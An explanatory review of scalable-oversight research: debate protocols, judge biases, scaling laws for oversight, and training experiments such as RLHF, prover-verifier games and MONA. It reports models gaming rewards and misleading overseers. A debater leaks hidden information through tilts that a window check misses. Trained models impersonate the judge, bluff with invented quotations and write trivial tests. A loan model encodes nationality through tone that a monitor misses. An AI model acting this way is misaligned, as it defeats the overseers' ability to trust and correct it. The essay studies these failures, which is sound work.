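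Alice can win with a false claim if Bob loses whenever he fails to find the flaw in her argument. But if the judge instead distrusts every long argument in which nobody has found a flaw, honest debaters with long, valid arguments lose too. This problem didn't arise in the prime-counting debate because Bob had unlimited computing power and could recount any range.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives Bob an easier task than finding the false part. He states a probability that each part is true, and Alice has to pick a part for which his probability is wrong. If there are a hundred parts and Bob can tell only that one of them is false, he can give each a probability of 99 percent. Alice gains nothing unless she can tell the false part from the others. If no feasible computation can do that, she can't offer better probabilities than Bob's.

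With this change, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. The guarantee again depends on a stability assumption, that the honest debater has an argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities of its parts. The honest debater may still lose when the only support for a true claim is a long chain of fragile steps.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of the debate and the input that the judge must read to decide correctly. Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a circuit that computes the answer, and Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the output Alice claimed for that gate and the gate's two inputs, which takes log₂(m) + 3 bits for a circuit with m gates. For any problem that efficient debates can settle, the number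 of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

The paper gives around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, regardless of how hard the problem is. That is roughly the minimum when the answer depends on every bit. The debate with logic gates takes more if the circuit is large, about 43 bits for a trillion gates. This is still very few, but these debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the verifier only has to check whether a gate follows its rule. The paper's open problems include how questions about human values would affect the count.

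### Why a sound protocol keeps the judge's discount

All the results that use an oracle compare the debate with the full computation run with that same oracle. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that such analyses treat human judgments "as defining what is correct". If three quarters of raters see a flaw in a sound study, these analyses count three quarters as the right answer. The proofs don't depend on what the oracle's answers are, so if a short-sighted judge replaces a far-sighted one, every theorem still holds but now guarantees the short-sighted judge's verdict.

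Suppose the lock-ins at the support desk are worth 10 to the company this quarter and cost it 30 later. The judge gives later consequences a tenth of their weight, so it values the lock-ins at 10 − 3 = 7 and approves them. If an opposing debater proves that the later cost is exactly 30, the judge accepts the figure, multiplies it by a tenth and still approves the lock-ins. The debater who argued for them is therefore the honest one by the theorem's standard.

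The Lipschitz condition offers some protection against small biases. If a judge's answers differ from a wiser judge's by at most one percentage point on every question and K is 10, the chance of approval after a full computation differs by at most ten points. But a steep discount is a large bias that changes the answer on whether to approve the lock-ins from no to yes, and the bound then no longer limits the verdict.

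Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the oracle "is likely to be flawed", and ask whether debate could tolerate errors on a limited set of questions or on a random set. Short-termism would be difficult to handle either way, because the errors fall on the questions where later consequences matter most, and a debater who knows the judge's weakness can steer the dispute toward those questions. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, which would help against individual mistakes but not if all the judges discount later consequences. Experiments have to measure how accurately real judges decide debates.

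A defender of debate could reply that the instructions could ask the judge about each quarter of the next ten years, including about consequences the judge would never have thought of, rather than for one quick opinion on the lock-ins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly describe their results as covering any solution that "extremely extensive human reflection" could verify.

This reply works if the judge overlooked something. If a manager forgot that customers will be furious when the lock-ins expire, one debater gains by bringing it up, so the manager will hear about it. Debate removes this source of drift, which may account for much of what looks like short-termism.

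It fails if the judge sees the later harm clearly but doesn't much care. Asking about forty quarters separately yields forty discounted answers, which add up to a discounted total. The computation doesn't change the judge's values either. In the model, the oracle answers each question independently and remembers nothing between questions, unless the instructions put a summary of earlier answers into the new question. The "extensive reflection" consists of many separate judgments by the judge as they are now. It is a separate question whether a person who actually lived with the evidence for a year would end up with different values.

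The instructions could, however, override the discount by having the judge rate how bad each quarter's harm would be if it happened today, with the ratings then added up using equal weights. The judge might apply no discount to these ratings, and the lock-ins would come out at 10 − 30 = −20. But someone has to choose the equal weights when writing the instructions. In the version of the protocol where the AI proposes its own plan, the judge also checks whether each step is clearly correct, so a manager who wants a good quarter can reject the step that weights all quarters equally.

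Amplification could make the discount steeper. Suppose a person evaluates a two-year plan by splitting it in half and giving the later half a tenth of the weight of the earlier half. Copies of the AI trained on this habit then split each year and each half-year the same way. The last of the eight quarters falls in the later half three times, so it gets a thousandth of the first quarter's weight, although the person gave the second year as a whole a tenth of the first year's weight. The fifth quarter counts as much as the second. Nobody involved thinks the quarters should be weighted this way. A careful person would notice and change the rule, but the method has no standard for judging the rule wrong.

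An alternative is to define the truth separately from the judge, as Zhang and colleagues do in their model of a person questioning a single AI. Each statement is true or false whatever the person thinks, and the person may make mistakes when checking it. In their example, a conference organizer checks the claim that a schedule has no conflicts by picking one of its J requirements at random. A schedule with a conflict fails the check with a probability of at least 1/J, and repeated checks build up evidence. If the person's error rate has known limits, Zhang and colleagues can bound the chance of ever accepting a false claim. But their model leaves out statements with no definite truth value. It can handle whether the lock-ins will cost 30, but it covers whether a cost of 30 next year matters as much as a cost of 30 today only if someone has already fixed the answer.

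### Winning correctly while serving another aim

Even when the judge has perfect values, a true claim usually has more than one winning argument, so debaters can choose which one to make. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue study what a debater can do with that choice. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage.

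The definition separates two scores. The task objective measures what the protocol is meant to reward, here winning the debate. The latent objective measures some other effect of the exchange. A strategy is task-admissible if its expected task score reaches a set threshold γ. In *task-admissible latent optimization*, an agent chooses the admissible strategy that maximizes the task score plus λ times the latent score, where λ is the weight the agent gives to the latent objective. The agent can do this without breaking any rule or causing a wrong verdict.

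To make the latent objective measurable, Holland and colleagues define it as disclosing a hidden yes-or-no fact that the judge did not ask about. They measure, in bits, how much the debate, as the judge sees it, reveals about the fact beyond what the question already revealed. They use the doubly-efficient protocol described above, with its stated probabilities. In each round, A honestly estimates the correct probability, then adds a small amount Δ if the hidden fact is true or subtracts Δ if it is false.

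B can't catch this if Δ is small enough, because B's own estimates contain sampling error. In the theorem, the limit is 1/(16d), where d is 150 times K, rounded up. Below that limit, A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the correct computation would give. The disclosure accumulates over T rounds and is at least proportional to Δ²T until it levels off near the total uncertainty about the hidden fact. The paper's discussion gives ΔT instead, but the theorem and its proof have the square, which makes disclosure through small tilts much slower. With K equal to 1, Δ must be below 1/2400, and the guaranteed disclosure levels off only after millions of rounds.

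The result is a formal example of aggregate drift, in which harm builds up across many actions that each passed their own check. It is narrower than the bridge example suggests. The measure captures what an observer could infer from the debate, whether or not the judge notices it or changes any belief. Some disclosure doesn't require a hidden aim. Holland and colleagues describe an algorithm that searches a list for any marked entry and returns the first one it finds. If one half of the list holds three times as many marked entries as the other, the location of the returned entry hints at which half has more.

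A partial remedy lets B challenge a pattern as well as a single figure, by claiming that A's probabilities have leaned in one direction over the last W rounds. The verifier then samples the oracle for every round in that window and averages the differences from A's probabilities. Averaging cancels most of the honest sampling error but leaves a steady tilt. A debater who tilts by at least 1/(d√W) wins at most one debate in 150, while one who doesn't tilt still wins at least three fifths of the time when the claim is true. Under these bounds, the window must be longer than 256 rounds to catch tilts that the single-round theorem allows.

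Longer windows let the verifier detect smaller tilts, but they also require more human judgment, because the verifier has to sample every round in the window. If a window covered the whole debate, the judgment required would grow with the length of the computation, which is what debate was supposed to avoid.

Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee limits the strategy they studied and doesn't make the transcript safe in general. A debater could still tilt its stated probabilities upward on odd rounds and downward on even rounds if the hidden fact is true, and do the reverse if it is false. The average tilt over any window with an even number of rounds would stay close to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could read the message. The check also compares stated probabilities with the oracle's answers, so it doesn't constrain a debater who picks among several true and relevant pieces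 of evidence about a bridge.

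## Experiments in which weaker judges check stronger systems

The proofs show what debate could achieve with ideal debaters, while experiments measure how often real judges reach the right answer when people or language models argue in front of them.

The usual experiment uses questions whose answers the experimenter already knows. The judge lacks something needed to answer them, such as a skill or access to a text, and the advisers have it. After the advisers debate, the experimenter compares the judge's verdict with the known answers.

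One baseline is direct answering, in which the judge gets no advice. Another is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In the standard version, the experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes 2024 experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Consultancy is easier to beat when the adviser has to defend answers it would not have chosen, so some newer experiments use open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it reached itself.

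The early results depended on what the judge could see. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that they hid from the judge, and debate beat consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that many errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including math, code and logic, and found that debate did not consistently beat direct answering when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the early gains came from fetching evidence for the judge, not from helping the judge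 check an argument.

### Human judges

The advisers in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* knew more than the judges but had no hidden text. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. For example, a judge had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each judge chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

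With debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain of 16 points. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, the debate group started well below the consultancy group and ended about nine points above it. Guessing would be right half the time, so the debate group went from worse than guessing to somewhat better.

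Voting helped more, raising group accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when the researchers combined the judges' verdicts and gave confident judges more weight. Confidence also gave some indication of whether an individual verdict was right. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75 percent of the time, but they accounted for only 28 percent of the judgments. A company that acted only on such verdicts would leave most cases undecided and get a quarter of the decided ones wrong.

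Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues that split a question into parts, as amplification does, so that each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### AI judges

Training an AI system requires far more judgments than people can supply, so a weaker AI often serves as the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One AI proposed an answer, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

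They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even if most answers are correct. The last column of the table shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own check (consultancy, then debate) |
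|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped three pairs and made no difference to the other two. For the first pair, the gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of summarizing it. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken.

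Where debate worked, it helped mainly by reducing the rate at which judges approved wrong answers, which fell by 7 to 10 points. Judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique may be enough for a single verdict.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The paper finds that the judge's raw ability does not predict where debate helps. But Elasky and colleagues' later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds results for math and describes the same split as a minimum level of capability that the judge needs. Both accounts fit the data because the judges that failed to check the critic were also among the less capable models.

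If very weak judges can't make use of a debate, another format may suit them better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers work through their disagreement step by step and present what they agree on. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3 percent better with this format than with debate, but the two stronger levels of judge did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. The advisers' agreement doesn't help the judge when both are wrong, a problem debate was supposed to protect against.

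Reading the debates also had mixed effects on AI judges that answered the same science questions as the human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though this drop may be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so the debates could lower their accuracy more than raise it. Adding judges did not reliably help either. In one test, researchers gave mistaken beliefs to some of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and had the three reach a consensus. Their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent during the discussion.

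### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

A judge that can oversee a slightly stronger system may fail against a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to estimate how quickly success falls. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behavior, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Like chess players, the models get Elo ratings. If the Houdini's rating in a game exceeds the Guard's by D points, the Guard's chance of winning is

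1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

With equal ratings the chance is one half. With a gap of 400 points it is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

A model whose general rating is 400 points higher isn't necessarily 400 points better at escaping oversight. Engels and colleagues therefore give each model a general rating, taken from a public leaderboard based on people's votes, and separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each of four games. They then fit a curve showing how much each extra point of general ability adds to skill in the game.

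In the debate game, the judge is the Guard. On a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were about as easy to judge as weaker ones. This is a promising pattern for debate, although on another set of questions stronger judges did hardly any better. By contrast, in a game where the Houdini hides a backdoor in a program, stronger Houdinis won more often and stronger Guards gained little. The stronger Houdinis won more because they were more likely to write backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

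The paper uses these curves to estimate how well a chain of oversight would work. In such a chain, a trusted AI checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every link has to hold, so three links that each hold 80 percent of the time all hold only 51 percent of the time. With the best number of links for a general gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success is 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for backdoors and 9.4 percent for a simulated escape from an AI company.

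Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. The debate judge's estimated success rate at a gap of 400 points is therefore barely better than guessing. The success rates in the other games fall further as the gap widens.

These extrapolations from fitted curves assume that the trends continue in straight lines. The Houdinis were models told to misbehave rather than models that had learned to do so. The results show how oversight could weaken as the gap grows, but the percentages are weak evidence about any real system.

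### Training the debaters

The recent experiments described so far prompted existing models to argue. Using debate to provide training rewards is a harder test of the method, because the AI can learn over many rounds which misleading arguments the judge accepts.

In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model labels answers and a stronger model trains on the labels. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Burns and colleagues showing that this can bring out abilities in the stronger model. But the stronger model can learn to exploit the labeler's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge, which stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on each answer, and the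 share of favorable votes was the reward.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90 percent of its answers contained them by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded with whatever share of the votes the answer lost. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when training used the true answers. Debate closed 45 percent of the fairly small gap between those two. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Without an answer key, a developer would not know when to stop training, so a method that gets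 worse after its peak is risky even if the peak is high.

Debate training also overcame a simple bad motive. Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers, but it learned to ignore the instruction because correct answers won more often. They call this a mild stress test, since a prompted aim may be much easier to remove than a learned one.

The gains depended on a strict limit of 50 to 150 words for the critic. Without one, the critic won almost every debate because the judge found its long arguments persuasive. Kenton and colleagues think current models will learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. A short limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic learned to bluff and invent quotations when the researchers weakened the judge further. Letting the first AI reply made the judge more accurate again,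 although both sides kept using the same kinds of pressure.

The LessWrong post *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a run in which the verdicts did get worse. A Qwen model debated math problems before a much weaker Llama judge. The critic learned to condemn every answer harshly, sometimes agreeing with it at first and then attacking it in its last turn. The judge rejected more and more correct answers. Even so, the share of correct answers kept rising, probably because a correct answer was still more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. This was a single run, and Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had largely mastered these problems before training.

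A critic that misleads the judge might be tolerable if the developer wants only better answers, but not if people rely on the judge's verdict, as managers would when deciding whether to release a new version of their support AI.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) approximated training by sampling many answers and critiques for each of 28 questions and favoring those that scored best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting answers by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. Also selecting the critiques for persuasiveness added almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic supplied by a fixed model did no better than no critic, so in their setting the critic had to train alongside the other AI. The results may differ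 because the Arcadia study used only 28 questions and because selecting among samples puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run does.

### What an answer key leaves out

All the accuracy figures above measure agreement with an answer key that the experimenter fixed in advance. This is a sensible way to test whether debate helps judges verify answers, but it cannot show whether the judge asked for the right thing, because the experimenter chose the question.

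At the support desk, the managers could test a debate about whether a repaired fault came back within a week, using the server log as the answer key. If debate raised their accuracy, they would have less verification drift. They could also test a debate about which of two lock-in offers brings in more renewals this quarter, with the sales figures as an equally good answer key. If the managers answered every question correctly in both tests, both would count as complete successes, although the second would help the company make its customers worse off.

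Even in math, the answer key covers only part of what people want. Kenton and colleagues scored only the final answer, so a correct result reached through faulty reasoning counted as a success. In a post about the experiment, Google DeepMind notes that people want maintainable code, not just code that passes tests. The team hopes to extend debate to such goals, but warns in its paper that persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

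The limitation remains even when the topic is controversial. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing prior beliefs judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent, with consultancy. Accuracy meant correctly judging whether a claim was factually true. Whether a lockdown's benefits justified its harms is a different kind of question, because two people could agree on every fact and still answer it differently.

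*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2025 debate study by Carro and colleagues that used subjective questions, which have no factual answers. Such a study can show which side persuades the judge and whether speaking second is an advantage, but researchers need a further standard to determine whether a verdict is accurate.

None of the experiments described here tested whether judges still stood by their verdicts months later, and none scored decisions by their long-run effects. An experimenter could do this for the lock-ins by recording the managers' verdict now and comparing it with an assessment made after the contracts expire. But the managers, their successors and the customers might assess the outcome differently, so the experimenter would have to decide whose assessment to treat as correct.

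## Training experiments on the pull toward checkable goals

Experimenters need an answer key to score a debate, and developers need a reward to train an AI system, so both favor questions that somebody can check. *Legibility bias* is the tendency of training by verification to favor goals, tasks and solutions that are easy to check, and it can arise even if every check is accurate.

### Tasks, grades and solutions

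The bias can begin with the choice of tasks. The software company can easily train its support AI to reset passwords, because a log records whether the customer got back in. Training it to tell customers whether the product suits them is much harder, because that may not be clear for a year. As a result, the AI becomes excellent at resets while its advice stays mediocre.

Within a task, the bias can come from how the work is graded. When the AI repairs a fault, the company can measure whether the error message is gone and how long the repair took, but the grade may leave out whether the next engineer will understand the repair. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled this kind of omission.

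Checkability can also affect which of two good solutions training favors. Suppose a reviewer can confirm a familiar fix in a minute, while an unusual fix that removes the underlying cause would take a day to assess. Reviewers will approve the familiar fix more reliably, so training will favor it, although nobody meant to discourage the better one. This isn't always a loss, since a fix that people understand is easier to maintain.

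The evidence about the choice of tasks is mostly indirect. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely adopted AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can verify in seconds. They predict "measurability-biased technical change", in which AI takes over whatever work people can reduce to a metric, however prestigious it was. Their paper is economic theory, and the adoption pattern has other possible explanations, such as the huge supply of text, images and code to train on.

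Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that the well-known public benchmarks for AI agents measure whether an agent can fix a software issue or find its way around a website. These scores do not show whether the agent keeps to its goal over a long series of actions. Developers who compete on such benchmarks have more reason to improve what the benchmarks measure.

Experiments have tested the effects of grading and of choosing between solutions more directly.

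### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to get high scores from the second. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects the people who check the answers.

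In one task, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on general preferences from a public chatbot site. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple.

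Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose in all of them. The last column of the table covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
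| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators tried as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. But the trained model had become better at quoting or inventing evidence and at keeping a bad argument consistent. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the dataset's tests, while a more readable one from before training passed 58.3 percent but failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

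When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the reward was the cause.

The result also matters for work on AI motives. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. An earlier probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model, and it did little better than guessing. Nobody had instructed this model to deceive, and it may have had no deceptive aim for a probe to find.

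Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators were in a hurry. But the basic pattern has since appeared in the debate training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which used a much stronger model and an AI judge.

### What readable answers cost

A reward can be completely accurate and still make work harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained an OpenAI model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions got longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. The reward used the final answer because it was easy to check, and left out readability, which declined.

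Kirchner and colleagues then tried to build readability into the reward by having a small AI, the verifier, predict whether each solution was correct. A larger AI, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it played a "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far, including those that had fooled earlier verifiers.

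Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find a convincing wrong solution, and people became better at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those of the model before training, and they were correct much more often. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that writing for a small AI also helped people. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

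The readable solutions were also less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60 percent for the readable solutions and 80 percent for the correctness-only model. If readability and accuracy really do conflict, training an AI to satisfy a weak checker means giving up correct answers that the checker can't follow.

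Part of the tax may come from the design of the experiment. The prover's text was both its working and its explanation, so pressure to write clearly could have interfered with solving the problem. Kirchner and colleagues suggested giving the two jobs to different models, and Kim and Lee did so. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The solver was right on 57.0 percent of new problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 percent. When Kim and Lee trained a single model by a method similar to the older one, it was right on only 22.3 percent.

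That comparison probably makes the translator look better than it is. The gap is much larger than the original tax, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single model may have done badly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The translated texts were shorter and better organized, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people find them easier to check.

Still, the experiment shows that checkable answers need not be much less accurate when a checkable argument for the correct answer exists. A translator could help the support desk's reviewers with the unusual fix by explaining why it removes the cause of the fault. It couldn't do much to help them check advice about whether a customer will be glad of the product next year, because rewording the advice can't supply facts that aren't available yet. Kirchner and colleagues give another example, face recognition, which people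 do easily but can hardly explain.

Both methods also need correct answers for the training problems. They make solutions easier to check on tasks that developers could already grade, so they do little to change which tasks developers choose.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

Process supervision seems useful when nobody can measure the final result, because a reviewer may still be able to judge the individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained models for math with people's judgments of each step. Kirchner and colleagues describe this kind of supervision as expensive. Outside mathematics, a step can also be correct and still be a poor choice.

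*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in a programming task. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote about ten test cases for a coding problem, and another language model scored them for validity and correctness. The Gemini model then wrote a program and earned a reward for each of its own tests that the program passed. Nobody scored how well the tests covered the problem.

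Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn the full score of 1 for the first step. If the program then passes 60 percent of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones, the totals are 1.6 and 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise the sum of its own reward and all later ones, so it favors trivial tests. Each step passes an accurate check, but combining them creates the exploit. The trained model did learn to write correct but overly simple tests, and it did poorly on a separate set of good tests despite its high measured reward.

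MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It uses the same rewards but cuts the link between steps. Each action is trained only on

immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In the example, trivial tests no longer gain anything from the easier program that follows, so the model has no reason to prefer them. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward and wrote better programs. Nobody had to notice the cheating for this to work.

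MONA also worked in a simulated loan office. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and raised doubts about identical finances when the teacher was English. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

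The monitor may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed the information through tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognizes each expected test and returns the right answer from a list. A support AI could also still flatter customers in every reply, because each flattering reply wins approval by itself. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making the steps as large as the overseer can still evaluate accurately, which requires knowing the largest step the overseer can handle.

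MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would have difficulty learning such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it beforehand. MONA deliberately strengthens one form of legibility bias, the preference for solutions people can follow, to rule out harmful plans they can't. Farquhar and colleagues consider this trade worthwhile for much more capable systems, but did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

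How far ahead the AI plans then depends on the overseer. "Myopic" describes only the training method, and the AI can still learn to make long-term plans, but only if the overseer has good foresight. If managers give so little weight to later downsides that they approve the lock-ins, MONA trains the AI to offer them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning could do better here if training lasted until the contracts expired and counted later losses in full, because the AI would then learn to avoid lock-ins that cost more than they bring in. MONA protects the company from plans that exploit how outcomes are measured, but it also prevents real outcomes from correcting the managers' mistakes.

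Farquhar and colleagues argue that approval based on consequences brings back the original problem. One example they cite is a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to counter flattery by showing people simulated consequences before they rate an AI's answer. The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues supports their argument. When they based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would decide the loan, the AI soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

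They suggest other ways to improve an overseer's foresight, including prediction markets and whole research projects. Like debate, these could reveal a drawback that the managers had missed, but could not make the managers care more about one they already knew about. Forecasts can also lead an overseer to approve the wrong thing. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer might approve the summary for that reason.

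All of this evidence comes from small settings. The language-model tasks had two steps each, and a third test used a simple grid in which an agent could block a camera to score the same goal twice. In the grid, agents trained to look further ahead were more likely to block the camera, but when the overseer's estimates were poor, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task at all. Nobody knows how this trade-off would turn out for real business decisions, whose effects may take months to appear.

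### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Software is a good place to study these effects outside the laboratory because it has automated tests that are easy to run and experienced people who can judge what the tests miss. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An AI proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and succeeds if the change passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer would review the change before merging it into the main version.

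The evaluation organization METR has compared the two standards twice. In the smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests on 38 percent of 18 issues, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then checked for problems the tests did not cover, such as missing documentation, poor test coverage, formatting errors and code that is hard to read or maintain. They concluded that automated scoring overestimates what the system can do.

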